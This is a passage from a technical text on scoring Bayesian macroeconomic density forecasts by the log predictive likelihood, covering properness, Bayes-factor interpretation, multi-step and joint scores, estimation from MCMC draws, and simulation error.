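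The logarithm is essentially the only score that is smooth, proper and local. Suppose the score is $s(g(y))$, a smooth function of the forecast density's height at the outcome. A forecaster who believes the density is $f$ chooses $g$ to maximize $\int f(y)\,s(g(y))\,dy$, subject to $g$ integrating to one. At the maximum, $f(y)\,s'(g(y))$ must equal the same constant $\lambda$ at every $y$, since otherwise moving a little probability from one place to another would raise the expected score. If the score is proper, $g = f$ must satisfy this condition, so $f\,s'(f) = \lambda$ for every possible height, and $s(f)$ must be $\lambda \ln f$ plus a constant. Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, proved the result for continuous variables, allowing an added term that depends only on the outcome and so can't affect a ranking.

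The theorem relies on a strict definition of "local". Under the broader definition in Ehm and Gneiting (2011), a local score can also depend on the slope and curvature of the density at the outcome, so other proper scores qualify, such as the Hyvärinen score.

Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. Bernardo held that only the probability a scientist attached to a small interval around the true value should count. Gneiting and Raftery find this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have long wanted credit for near misses. Because the LPL is local, it can give two forecasts the same score even when one puts most of its probability much closer to the outcome. For example, forecasts A and B both give a 10 percent chance to growth between 0 and 2 percent. A puts the other 90 percent of its probability between 2 and 4, while B puts it between 8 and 10. Both spread the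 probability evenly within each range. If growth turns out to be 1 percent, both densities have a height of 0.05 there, so both get an LPL of −3.00. The medians are 2.9 and 8.9, so the absolute errors are 1.9 and 7.9.

Most people would call A the better forecast, and the continuous ranked probability score, which takes distance into account, would also rank it higher. The argument for the log score is that both forecasts assigned the same probability to what happened, and that B would score worse over many quarters anyway if growth of 8 percent never occurred. The disagreement between the two scores is small for the single-peaked densities that most macroeconomic models produce, because these are rarely low near their peaks. It matters more for models with several regimes, whose densities can have two peaks.

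### The cost of misjudged uncertainty

Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Three forecasters all predict the correct mean, but their forecasts have standard deviations of 1, 2 and 0.5.

| Forecast density | Expected LPL | Shortfall from the truth | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(0, 1), correct spread | −1.42 | 0 | 0.80 |
| N(0, 4), spread twice too wide | −1.74 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
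| N(0, 0.25), spread half as wide as it should be | −2.23 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

MAE is the same for all three densities because they share a median. The expected LPL differs, and halving the spread lowers it about two and a half times as much as doubling the spread does. Overconfidence lowers it more than equal caution because the penalty for a miss grows with the square of the standardized error, while the penalty for width grows only with the logarithm of $\sigma$. A density ten times too wide lowers the expected LPL by 1.8, while one ten times too narrow lowers it by 47.

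Small errors in the spread lower the expected score only slightly. A spread 10 percent too wide lowers it by 0.009, and one 10 percent too narrow lowers it by 0.012.

The general formula also covers a wrong centre. If the truth is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the forecast is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the shortfall is

$$\ln\frac{\sigma}{s} + \frac{s^2 + (m-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

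With the right spread, a centre that is off by half a standard deviation lowers the expected ALPL by 0.125. Doubling the spread lowers it by as much as moving the centre off by 0.8 standard deviations. The ALPL therefore combines errors in the centre and the spread, and a low value doesn't show which kind the model made. The formula also implies that a forecaster whose centre is unreliable should widen the density, to a variance of $s^2 + (m-\mu)^2$. Bayesian models do something like this automatically when they average over uncertain parameters.

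A forecast's spread can also be right on average but wrong in every quarter. If the true standard deviation is 1 in half of all quarters and 3 in the other half, a model with constant variance will estimate the average variance, 5 (a standard deviation of 2.24). Its expected LPL is −2.22. A model with the same point forecasts but the correct standard deviation in each quarter has an expected LPL of −1.97, a gain of 0.26. This is why stochastic volatility tends to improve the ALPL more than the MAE.

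The weather forecasts also fit this pattern. Under the log score, the best widening factor for normal densities is the root mean square of the standardized errors. It was 2.41, well above the 1.55 obtained by dividing the typical error by the typical spread, which suggests that the five runs sometimes agreed closely and were still wrong. A few such cases have a large effect on the log score, as do extreme quarters in macroeconomic data. The best factor under the CRPS, which grows only in proportion to a large miss, was 1.62.

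### Odds between models, one quarter ahead

For forecasts one quarter ahead, the log score, unlike any other score, also measures how the data change the odds between two models.

Bayes' rule says that after each new quarter, an economist should multiply the odds on model 1 against model 2 by the ratio of the probabilities the models gave to what happened:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid y_{1:t+1})}{P(M_2 \mid y_{1:t+1})} = \frac{p(y^{o}_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}, M_1)}{p(y^{o}_{t+1} \mid y_{1:t}, M_2)} \times \frac{P(M_1 \mid y_{1:t})}{P(M_2 \mid y_{1:t})}$$

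Here $y_{t+1}$ stands for all the series in the model, not GDP growth alone. The logarithm of the ratio is the difference between the two models' LPLs. The odds after one quarter are the starting odds for the next, so over $N$ quarters the log odds change by the sum of the LPL differences, which is $N$ times the difference in ALPL. The exponential of that sum is the predictive Bayes factor.

The reason the chain works is that any joint density factors into one-step pieces:

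$$p(y_{T+1}, \ldots, y_{T+N} \mid y_{1:T}) = \prod_{s=1}^{N} p(y_{T+s} \mid y_{1:T+s-1})$$

The product of the one-step densities is thus the probability density the model gave, at the start, to the entire path the economy took. Geweke and Amisano (2009) use the same identity in *Optimal Prediction Pools* to show that a Bayesian model's log score, summed from the first observation, equals its log marginal likelihood. This is the standard Bayesian measure of how well a model accounts for the data.

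An ALPL difference of only 0.05 over 100 quarters gives a log Bayes factor of 5, which multiplies the odds in favor of the better-scoring model by 148. *Scalable inference for a full multivariate stochastic volatility model* (2015) cites the convention that a log Bayes factor above 5 is very strong evidence. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* (2026) accumulates one-month-ahead predictive likelihoods from January 2000 to March 2021. VARs with stochastic volatility finished about 2.17 log points ahead of one with constant variance, which multiplies the odds by roughly 9. The gaps between versions with two, four and six lags were within 0.10, which is next to no evidence, and their order changed once the pandemic months were included.

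Because the sum has one term per quarter, an economist can see how much each quarter contributed to it. Geweke (1994), in *Bayesian Comparison of Econometric Models*, recommends using these terms as a diagnostic. An unusually low term marks a quarter whose outcome was improbable under the model, and comparing two models' terms shows which quarters contributed most to the difference between them.

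Geweke also explains why the evaluation should start after an initial stretch of data. Priors are often vague, and a vague prior spreads its weight over such a wide range of coefficients that it gives almost no probability to any particular early observation. A Bayes factor over the full sample can then penalize a model for its vague prior alone. An initial estimation sample, such as 1960 to 1999, replaces that prior with a posterior shaped by the data. He adds that investigators normally use all available data to choose their models, so only observations that arrive after that choice are a fair test. Few evaluations meet this standard, since most economists test their models on data they already knew when choosing them.

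The odds reading requires a predictive density that averages over the posterior, as in the integral given earlier. If the economist plugs in a single set of estimates, the log score is still proper, but the sum is only approximately a log Bayes factor. Gneiting and Raftery cite a result by Dawid that the ratio of the two approaches one as the sample grows. The estimation window also has to expand, because the predictive densities multiply to the marginal likelihood only if each one is conditioned on all earlier quarters.

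The odds also rest on the assumption that one of the models is true. Geweke and Amisano stress that when none is, the posterior probability still goes to zero for every model except the one closest to the truth, even if the others contain useful information. They compared six models of daily S&P 500 returns, with forecasts from December 1976 to December 2005. Models that were clearly inferior by the usual criteria received positive weight in the best combination of densities, and such combinations substantially outperformed the best single model. So odds of 148 to 1 against a model don't justify ignoring its forecasts.

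Because the score is relative, even the best-scoring model's probabilities may be unreliable. A companion study of five return models, *Comparing and evaluating Bayesian predictive distributions of asset returns* (Geweke and Amisano, 2010), therefore also checked each model on its own, using the probability it had given to values at or below each outcome. If a model's densities are right, these probabilities should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each approach revealed strengths and weaknesses that the other did not.

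### Why the odds reading fails at longer horizons

Take forecasts two quarters ahead. The sum of their LPLs contains terms such as

$$\ln p(y_3 \mid y_1) + \ln p(y_4 \mid y_1, y_2)$$

The joint density of quarters 3 and 4 has $p(y_4 \mid y_1, y_2, y_3)$ in place of the second term. The forecast of quarter 4 doesn't condition on quarter 3, although the sum already counts quarter 3 as evidence. So the exponential of the sum isn't the density of any set of data, and a ratio of two such exponentials isn't a Bayes factor. A slump that begins in one quarter can worsen four consecutive forecasts made four quarters ahead, and adding their LPLs counts the same slump as four separate surprises. In a chain of one-step forecasts, the data used to forecast the next quarter already include the start of the slump.

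A single long-horizon forecast updates the odds between models properly, but the sum of the log predictive likelihoods, and therefore the ALPL, cannot be interpreted this way. Each long-horizon density still gets a proper score, and the ALPL difference still estimates which model's densities at that horizon are closer to the truth.

Pajor, Osiewalski and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian ex Post Evaluation of Recursive Multi-Step-Ahead Density Prediction*, propose a way to recover the odds. Suppose the economist has observed $s$ quarters after the training sample ends at $T$, and then learns the outcome $k$ quarters further on. By the chain rule, the log odds change by

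$$\underbrace{\ln \frac{p(y_{T+s+k} \mid y_{1:T+s}, M_1)}{p(y_{T+s+k} \mid y_{1:T+s}, M_2)}}_{\text{forecast } k \text{ quarters ahead}} + \underbrace{\sum_{l=1}^{s} \ln \frac{p(y_{T+l} \mid y_{1:T+l-1}, M_1)}{p(y_{T+l} \mid y_{1:T+l-1}, M_2)}}_{\text{updating}}$$

This is a Bayes factor because it compares the joint density each model gave to the $s$ observed quarters and the one later outcome. When averaged over all values of $s$, the forecasting part is the ordinary ALPL difference at horizon $k$. The updating part is the average of the running totals of one-step differences, which is the same for every horizon.

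One test of the idea used artificial data with three variables, generated from known models. One process had constant variances and the other had volatility that changed over time. Each series had 175 observations for training and 100 for evaluation. By ALPL alone, the true model didn't always rank first. With constant variances, it ranked first up to four steps ahead and then fell just behind a model with an unnecessary volatility factor. With changing volatility, another model scored higher at four, five and six steps. With the updating part included, the true model ranked first at every horizon in both cases.

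This is weaker evidence for the combined measure than it seems. The true model lost only narrowly, by at most 0.01 per forecast in base-10 logs. The updating part is made of one-step scores, which already ranked the true model first, and it is far larger than the forecasting part. If model 1 gains 0.05 per quarter on one-step forecasts, its running total averages about 2.5 over 100 quarters, while the forecasting part remains an average per quarter. The longer the evaluation sample, the less the long-horizon forecasts can affect the result.

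Pajor and colleagues then compared 17 models of unemployment, inflation and a short-term interest rate. They scored forecasts over 2002Q1 to 2015Q4 for the United States and 2013Q1 to 2020Q2 for Poland. The table covers the models that ranked first at one and eight quarters ahead in each country.

| Country | How variances change in the model | ALPL rank, 1 quarter | ALPL rank, 4 quarters | ALPL rank, 8 quarters | Rank at 8 quarters with updating |
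|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | React to recent shocks; fat tails | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| US | One hidden factor scales them all | 11 | 3 | 1 | 11 |
| Poland | Hidden factor and reaction to recent shocks | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Poland | One hidden factor scales them all | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

In the US data, the best model at one quarter ahead ranked eighth at eight quarters, and the best model at eight quarters ranked eleventh at one. The rank correlation between the ALPL orderings at these two horizons was 0.44 for the US and 0.67 for Poland. With updating included, the correlations were 0.995 and 1.000, so the models ranked almost identically at both horizons.

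In the US results at eight quarters, the model with one hidden volatility factor had the higher predictive density in 33 of 49 forecasts, and its ALPL was 0.084 higher in base-10 logs than that of the model with reactive variances. The updating part of the sum favoured the model with reactive variances by much more, 2.77. The total therefore favoured that model by 2.69, moving the odds toward it by a factor of about 490.

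That factor is informative about which model better describes the economy. For a central bank that wants a density for inflation two years ahead, the plain ALPL at that horizon is more directly relevant. *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (2016) takes this view, noting that a model that forecasts well in the short term may be useless several steps ahead, and fits its combination of forecasts separately for each horizon. However, the Polish averages are based on only 23 forecasts per horizon, and forecasts eight quarters ahead overlap, so the change of winner there could be due to chance.

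### One variable or several

A model of several series gives a marginal density for each series and a joint density for all of them. The ALPL in the formula at the start uses the marginal density of one variable, so it ranks models by how well they forecast that variable, such as GDP growth or inflation. Evaluating the joint density at the vector of all outcomes gives a joint ALPL, which also depends on how well the model captures the way the variables move together.

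Suppose GDP growth and inflation each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.6. Model A uses the true joint distribution. Model B has the right density for each variable but treats them as independent. Both models have an expected marginal ALPL of −1.42 for each variable. The expected joint ALPL is −2.84 for B, the sum of its marginal scores, and −2.61 for A. The gain of 0.22 from modeling the correlation equals $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - 0.6^2)$. An economist who cares about the chance of low growth and high inflation in the same quarter needs the joint score to detect this difference.

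Berg (2015), in *Multivariate Forecasting with BVARs and DSGE Models*, found signs of this effect in the euro area. Between 1999 and 2011, three DSGE models, whose equations are derived from assumptions about how households and firms make decisions, scored better on joint densities than the accuracy of their point forecasts suggested. The largest of them beat all competitors, including BVARs, for most sets of variables. Berg suspects that economic theory gave the models plausible correlations between the forecasts. But he also found their probabilities unreliable for some events involving several variables, so a high joint score does not guarantee that every probability derived from the density is sound.

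The ranking can depend on the models and variables chosen. *Marginalized predictive likelihood comparisons of linear Gaussian state-space models* (Warne, Coenen and Christoffel) compares a DSGE model with a BVAR and other models over the same years. The BVAR was generally ahead, though its performance deteriorated substantially when the Great Recession began. The earlier *Predictive likelihood comparisons with DSGE and DSGE-VAR models* (Warne, Coenen and Christoffel, 2013) shows how to compute the predictive likelihood for any subset of the variables at any horizon, with the marginal and joint scores as special cases.

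Scoring a shared subset of variables makes VARs of different sizes comparable. Their full joint ALPLs are not comparable, because a joint density for three variables and one for seven describe different things. Marginal likelihoods have the same problem. Ding and Karlsson (2012) propose comparing VARs of different sizes on a core group of variables that every model includes. The larger model may use its extra series to forecast the core, but its forecasts of the extra series don't count toward its score.

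LPLs for only a subset of the variables can't be used to compute the Bayes factor, which needs the joint density of all the data. For example, a VAR's LPLs for GDP growth condition on past inflation and interest rates but don't score the forecasts of those series. Their sum is a good measure of growth forecasts, but it isn't the log density of a dataset, even one quarter ahead. Conversely, a large difference in joint ALPL can come from variables the reader doesn't care about. In *Large Bayesian Tensor VARs with Stochastic Volatility* (2024), which covers 40 quarterly US series, adding a common volatility factor raised the one-quarter-ahead joint ALPL from −8 to about −3. The average gain is about 0.125 per variable, but the joint ALPL doesn't show how much, if at all, the GDP growth forecasts improved.

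### Units and predictability

An ALPL of −1.83 can't be read in percentage points the way an MAE can, because the height of a density depends on the units of the variable. Reporting quarterly growth without annualizing it divides every value by four, which makes the density four times narrower and four times taller and raises each LPL by $\ln 4$, or 1.39. Writing growth as 0.02 instead of 2 percent raises each LPL by 4.61. Neither change makes the forecasts better. An LPL can be positive, since a density can be higher than one. For example, a normal density with a standard deviation of 0.2 has a height of about 2 at its centre, which gives an LPL of 0.69.

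Differences between models' scores don't have this problem. A change of units adds the same constant to every model's score, so the constant cancels. A nonlinear conversion, such as from log growth to compounded annual growth, also leaves the differences unchanged if the economist converts each density properly, because the adjustment varies with the outcome but is the same for every model. The base of the logarithm does affect differences. Pajor and colleagues use base 10, so their figures need to be multiplied by 2.30 to match natural logs.

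Even in the same units, some variables are harder to predict than others. Suppose an economist forecasts an interest rate with a true standard deviation of 0.25 points and GDP growth with one of 2.7 points, and gets both densities exactly right. The expected LPL is −0.03 for the interest rate and −2.41 for growth. The scores differ only because growth is harder to predict. Gneiting and Raftery point out more generally that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. An ALPL for a calm decade will also tend to exceed one for a decade with a crisis, so two models' ALPLs are comparable only if they cover the same variable, horizon and quarters.

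## Computing the log predictive likelihood from simulated forecasts

The worked examples so far used normal densities, which have a formula for their height at any value. Most Bayesian forecasting models have no such formula for their predictive densities, even one step ahead, according to *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025). The economist has only simulated draws, say 10,000 possible growth rates for 2026Q4, but the LPL requires the height of the density at the realized value. If growth turns out to be 2.3147 percent, probably none of the draws will equal it.

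Economists estimate the predictive density at the realized outcome mainly by averaging exact densities over the parameter draws, smoothing the simulated outcomes, or fitting a normal curve to them.

### Averaging over the parameter draws

The posterior simulation produces $J$ sets of parameters, $\theta^{(1)}, \dots, \theta^{(J)}$. Given any one set, next quarter's density usually does have a formula. In a VAR with normal shocks, for example, it is normal. The mixture-of-parameters estimator, also called the Rao–Blackwell estimator, averages the heights of these densities at the outcome:

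$$\hat p\,(y^{o}_{T+1} \mid y_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p\,(y^{o}_{T+1} \mid y_{1:T}, \theta^{(j)})$$

For an autoregression with stochastic volatility, the algorithm in *Dealing with Stochastic Volatility in Time Series Using the R Package stochvol* (2019) amounts to four steps:

1. Run the posterior simulation on the data up to the origin and no further.
2. For each draw, simulate next quarter's log variance $v$ from its own equation, starting from the drawn current value.
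3. Compute the forecast mean from the drawn coefficients and the standard deviation as $\exp(v/2)$. Evaluate that normal density at the outcome.
4. Average the $J$ heights and take the log.

Suppose three draws give means of 3.5, 3.2 and 3.8 percent and standard deviations of 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5, and actual growth is 1 percent. The normal densities at 1 percent are 0.091, 0.108 and 0.083. Their average is 0.094, so the LPL is −2.36. This method doesn't require simulating growth rates. *Shrinkage in the Time-Varying Parameter Model Framework Using the R Package shrinkTVP* (2019) uses it for regressions whose coefficients change over time.

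In a VAR, scoring GDP growth alone requires only growth's mean and variance. For a joint score on a few variables, *Forecasts with Bayesian vector autoregressions under real time conditions* keeps the matching entries of the mean vector and the matching rows and columns of the covariance matrix. A joint score for a large system takes more computing because each draw requires evaluating a normal density in many dimensions. *Sparse Bayesian time-varying covariance estimation in many dimensions* (2016) describes two ways to average over the draws for factor models, in which a few hidden series drive many observed ones. It recommends the one that requires this full evaluation, despite the extra computing.

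### Average first, then take the log

The log has to come after the average over draws. If two draws give density heights of 0.2 and 0.02, the average height is 0.11 and its log is −2.21. Averaging the two logs instead, −1.61 and −3.91, gives −2.76. The formula in Gustafsson and Villani correctly averages over draws within each quarter, takes the log, and then sums over quarters.

The average of the logs can never exceed the log of the average. It equals the log of the geometric mean of the heights, which is 0.063 here. If the economist computed that geometric mean at every possible growth rate, the area under the resulting curve would be less than one, unless all the draws gave the same density. The curve would then not be a density, so the average of the logs would not be the log score of a density forecast.

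The mistake has the largest effect when the parameters are uncertain. If the log heights are roughly normally distributed across draws with standard deviation $s$, averaging the logs lowers the LPL by about $s^2/2$. With $s = 0.3$ that is 0.045, close to the ALPL difference of 0.05 that changed the odds by a factor of 148 in the earlier example. Larger models tend to have more uncertain parameters, so the mistake biases comparisons toward smaller models.

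There is a practical trap too. When an outcome lies very far from the forecast, a height can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero. To avoid this, programmers keep the log heights $\ell_j$, subtract the largest one, $\ell_{\max}$, and add it back at the end:

$$\ln \hat p = \ell_{\max} + \ln\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{\ell_j - \ell_{\max}}\right)$$

### More than one quarter ahead

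For longer horizons, the density given the parameters also depends on what happens in the quarters between. Pajor and colleagues handle this by simulating the path up to the quarter before the target and then using the exact one-step density for the last step:

$$\hat p\,(y^{o}_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T}) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p\,(y^{o}_{T+h} \mid y_{1:T},\, \tilde y^{(j)}_{T+1}, \dots, \tilde y^{(j)}_{T+h-1},\, \theta^{(j)})$$

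The values with a tilde are simulated. They must include every variable in the model, since each may affect the next quarter's forecast. Standard forecast simulations, such as the one in *Forecasting with Bayesian Panel Vector Autoregressions Using the R Package bpvars*, already produce paths for all the variables.

This example uses the earlier autoregression, with $c = 2.17$, $b = 0.3$, growth of 4.3 percent in the latest quarter, and shocks with a standard deviation of 2.5. The forecast is for two quarters ahead, when growth turns out to be 1 percent. One simulated path has growth of 5 percent in the first quarter, which gives a mean of 3.67 for the second and a density of 0.090 at the outcome. Another has growth of 1 percent in the first quarter, which gives a mean of 2.47 and a density of 0.134. The average of the two densities is 0.112, and its log, the LPL, is −2.19. An economist who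 used actual first-quarter growth instead of the simulated values would be scoring a one-quarter-ahead forecast by mistake.

In a linear model, the economist doesn't even need to simulate a path. With these parameters, growth two quarters ahead is exactly normal, with mean 3.21 and standard deviation 2.61, so the LPL is −2.24. The two simulated paths gave a similar value. With stochastic volatility, the economist has to simulate the future variances but can still compute the rest exactly. *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels* does this for each posterior draw, because simulating the future values of hidden factors can be numerically unstable.

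### Estimates from simulated outcomes

The other two estimators start from simulated outcomes $\tilde y^{(j)}$ for the target quarter itself. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump on each one and adds up the bumps:

$$\hat p\,(y^{o}) = \frac{1}{J w}\sum_{j=1}^{J} K\left(\frac{y^{o} - \tilde y^{(j)}}{w}\right)$$

The bump $K$ is usually a standard normal density, and the bandwidth $w$ sets its width. A common rule is $w = 1.06\,A\,J^{-1/5}$, where $A$ is the smaller of the draws' standard deviation and their interquartile range divided by 1.34. For 10,000 draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, as in the 2026Q4 density sketched earlier, the bandwidth is about 0.45 points.

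The normal approximation is simpler still. The economist computes the mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ of the simulated outcomes and evaluates a single normal density:

$$\hat p\,(y^{o}) = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(y^{o}-\hat\mu)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}\right)$$

This removes any skew or fat tails the model produced. The earlier density with a 10 percent recession risk has a mean of 2.03 and a standard deviation of 3.04. Replacing it with a normal density changes the LPL considerably:

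| Growth outcome | LPL of the exact density | LPL of the normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | −1.72 | −2.08 |
| −2 percent | −3.90 | −2.91 |
| −8 percent | −5.11 | −7.47 |

The approximation understates the log predictive likelihood in ordinary quarters and deep slumps, and overstates it in between. It would therefore miss most of the advantage of a model built to capture recession risk.

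### Why kernel estimates fail in the tails

A kernel estimate is accurate where there are many draws. In the 2026Q4 sketch, about 1,330 of 10,000 draws fall within one bandwidth of the centre, and the estimated height there has a random error of roughly 2 percent. Only about 12 draws fall within one bandwidth of −6 percent, so the random error there is about 20 percent. Smoothing also makes the estimate there about 12 percent too high on average, because it spreads probability outward.

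The kernel estimate becomes far too small beyond the most extreme draw. The lowest of 10,000 draws from this density would typically be about −8.1 percent. Below that value, the estimate falls off like the tail of a single kernel with a standard deviation of 0.45, much faster than the density itself, which has a standard deviation of 2.7. For growth of −12 percent, the true LPL is about −16, but the kernel estimate gives about −46. In an evaluation of 100 quarters, this estimation error in a single quarter would lower the ALPL by 0.3.

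If the draws are independent, using ten times as many reduces the typical error of a kernel estimate by a factor of only about 2.5, and that of an average over parameter draws by a factor of about 3.2.

### What Krüger and colleagues proved and found

Krüger, Lerch and colleagues (2020) studied these choices systematically in *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output*. They asked whether each estimate's expected score approaches that of the exact predictive density as the number of draws grows. For the log score, this means that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and exact densities goes to zero.

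They proved that the mixture-of-parameters estimate passes under strict conditions: the outcome must lie in a bounded interval, and the density must be continuous and positive throughout it. A normal density for GDP growth covers all real numbers, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to it. They believe weaker conditions would be enough, and point out that computers often cut off the far tails anyway. The kernel estimate needs further conditions on the kernel, the bandwidth and the dependence between draws, which are hard to check in practice. The normal approximation fails unless the predictive density is normal.

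They do see a partial defence of the normal approximation, since its log scores rank models exactly as the Dawid–Sebastiani score does. That score is proper, but it uses only the mean and variance of the draws, so it can't distinguish between two densities that have the same mean and variance.

The CRPS is much easier to estimate from simulated forecasts than the log predictive likelihood. The simulated outcomes alone, without smoothing, give a score that converges for any predictive density with a finite mean. Averaging the conditional predictive distributions over the parameter draws gives an expected score that is at least as good for any number of draws.

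These theorems don't establish how fast the estimates converge, so the evidence on speed comes from simulations. Krüger and colleagues generated autocorrelated draws from a known distribution, a Student *t* with 14 degrees of freedom, and repeated the exercise 1,000 times. The mixture-of-parameters estimate needed only 50 draws under the log score, and 150 under the CRPS, to beat a kernel estimate based on 20,000. *Variational Approximation of Factor Stochastic Volatility Models* (2020) correctly describes an average over draws and a kernel estimate as both converging to the same density, but this description leaves out the difference in speed.

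They then forecast US GDP growth one quarter ahead for the 74 quarters from 1996Q2 to 2014Q3, using an expanding window. The model was an autoregression whose shock variance switches between two levels. At each origin they ran 16 separate simulations and kept 40,000 draws from each. The mixture-of-parameters scores varied least across the 16 runs at every number of draws, and they also tended to be better. The kernel scores varied substantially when there were few draws. Results two and three quarters ahead were similar. The exact predictive density is unknown in this application, so the variation between runs is more informative than which scores were better. All the runs used the same model and data, so any difference between them is simulation noise.

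Krüger and colleagues recommend the mixture-of-parameters estimator wherever the conditional density has a formula, particularly under the log score. If there is no formula, they suggest computing the CRPS from the simulated outcomes. In a literature survey that accompanies their 2019 preprint, they list 30 studies that computed log scores by averaging over parameter draws, 6 that used a kernel and 7 that used a normal approximation. Most of the 13 studies that used a kernel or a normal approximation were macroeconomic.

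The average over draws can also be noisy, because a handful of draws can dominate it when the forecast misses badly. Suppose the drawn standard deviations for next quarter centre on 2.5 points, and one draw in forty exceeds 3.73. If the forecast misses by 1 point, a draw of 3.73 contributes about 0.7 times as much to the average as a draw of 2.5. If it misses by 10 points, the draw of 3.73 contributes 55 times as much. Agrawal and Domke (2025), in *Understanding the difficulties of posterior predictive estimation*, show that this noise can grow rapidly when new data differ from the training data and when the model has more hidden quantities to average over. In some of their examples, the estimated log density was off by hundreds of units even with a million draws. Estimating the density of one variable in an ordinary quarter is far easier, but estimating a joint density for 20 variables in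 a crisis quarter may not be.

### Autocorrelated draws and simulation error

Economists usually simulate the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), in which each draw starts from the one before. Neighbouring draws are therefore correlated and carry less information than independent ones. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 and dies out geometrically, 10,000 draws have an effective sample size of about $10{,}000 \times (1-0.9)/(1+0.9)$, which means they carry only as much information as roughly 530 independent draws.

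The number of effective draws per second of computing depends heavily on the algorithm. *Bayesian inference, on-line forecasting and model choice for large VAR models* compares two ways of drawing the hidden volatilities, each with 15,000 retained draws. For the middle half of the volatilities, the proposed sampler produced between 0.81 and 1.23 effective draws per second, and the standard sampler produced between 0.21 and 0.38.

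Many researchers thin their draws, for example by keeping every tenth, to reduce autocorrelation, and about one in four of the surveyed papers reports doing so. In the preprint's simulations, 40,000 unthinned draws outperformed 4,000 draws thinned from the same 40,000 in every case. The loss from thinning was modest for the mixture-of-parameters estimate and very large for the kernel estimate. Thinning saves storage but discards information from draws that have already been computed.

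Noise in the estimated height of the predictive density also lowers the LPL on average, for the same reason that averaging logs does. If the estimate has a relative error of 20 percent, the expected LPL is about 0.02 too low. Averaging over many quarters doesn't remove this bias, so a model with a slow-mixing sampler scores too low relative to a benchmark whose density the economist can compute more precisely.

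The most direct way to measure simulation error is to repeat the whole evaluation with new random seeds. Suppose five runs give ALPL differences of 0.041, 0.052, 0.047, 0.055 and 0.045. Their mean is 0.048 and their standard deviation is 0.006, which is the simulation error of a single run. Dividing by $\sqrt{5}$ gives the error of the five-run mean, about 0.0025. For the final figure, pooling the draws from all five runs within each quarter before taking the log is better than averaging the five results, because it also reduces the downward bias.

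Repeating the simulations takes a lot of computation. Gustafsson and Villani stress that the log score already requires a complete simulation at every origin. Two models, 100 origins and five repeats require 1,000 simulations, though they can run in parallel. Repeating only the quarters with the lowest LPLs, which usually contribute most of the noise, takes less computation. An error of 0.5 in one such quarter moves a 100-quarter ALPL by 0.005, while an error of 0.01 in each of the other 99 moves it by only about 0.001, because independent errors largely cancel. Faster approximations to the posterior, such as the variational method Gustafsson and Villani propose, also reduce the computation but can add a systematic error that new seeds won't reveal.

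### What to report

A study should name the estimator, since an ALPL from a normal approximation and one from an average over parameter draws aren't strictly comparable. It should also give the number of draws kept at each origin, the number discarded at the start of the chain and any thinning. *Minnesota BART* (Lima, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) forecasts with 22 US quarterly series and an expanding window, and it provides most of this information. It writes out the average of normal densities and reports keeping 5,000 draws after discarding 30,000. However, its main text gives no simulation error, so a reader can't tell how much of a small gap between two models would remain with a new random seed.

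The economist should report that error next to the ALPL difference, for example as "0.048 (simulation error 0.0025)". If the error is not much smaller than the difference, the economist should run more draws before interpreting the ranking. More computing time will reduce this error, but not the uncertainty that comes from having few quarters in the evaluation sample.

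## Reading scores relative to a benchmark

An MAE of 1.52 percentage points for GDP growth could be excellent in a decade with a deep recession and poor in a calm one. Economists therefore compare it with the benchmark's MAE for the same quarters. They usually divide one MAE by the other, but they subtract the ALPLs.

### One row of a results table

This invented row covers forecasts of GDP growth one quarter ahead, over 80 quarters:

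| Benchmark MAE | Model MAE | Relative MAE | Benchmark ALPL | Model ALPL | ALPL difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.60 | 1.52 | 0.95 | −2.10 | −2.05 | 0.05 |

The relative MAE is 1.52 / 1.60 = 0.95, so the model's average absolute error is 5 percent smaller than the benchmark's. Some economists instead report a skill score, which is one minus this ratio, or 0.05 in this example. Higher skill scores are better. Taveeapiradeecharoen and Aunsri (2025), in *Forecasting in small open emerging economies*, report skill scores for Thai inflation forecasts, with an autoregression as the benchmark. Readers need to know which convention a table follows, because 0.95 means a modest gain as a ratio but a nearly perfect forecast as a skill score.

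The ALPL difference is −2.05 − (−2.10) = 0.05. To interpret it, let $r_t$ be the model's density at the outcome in quarter $t$ divided by the benchmark's density there. The ALPL difference is the average of $\ln r_t$, so

$$\exp(\Delta \text{ALPL}) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{N} r_t\right)^{1/N}$$

The right-hand side is the geometric mean of the density ratios. Here it is $e^{0.05} = 1.05$, so in a typical quarter the model put about 5 percent more density on the outcome than the benchmark did, or equivalently about 5 percent more probability on a narrow band around the outcome. Individual quarters can differ a lot from this. For example, two quarters with ratios of 2 and 0.55 also have a geometric mean of 1.05, although their arithmetic mean is 1.28.

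Over 80 quarters the differences add up to 80 × 0.05 = 4 log points, and $e^4$ is about 55. If both models describe growth alone and started with even odds, the odds are now about 55 to 1 in favour of the new model. The same difference per quarter would give odds of only 2.7 to 1 after 20 quarters. The scores can be interpreted as odds only for forecasts one quarter ahead.

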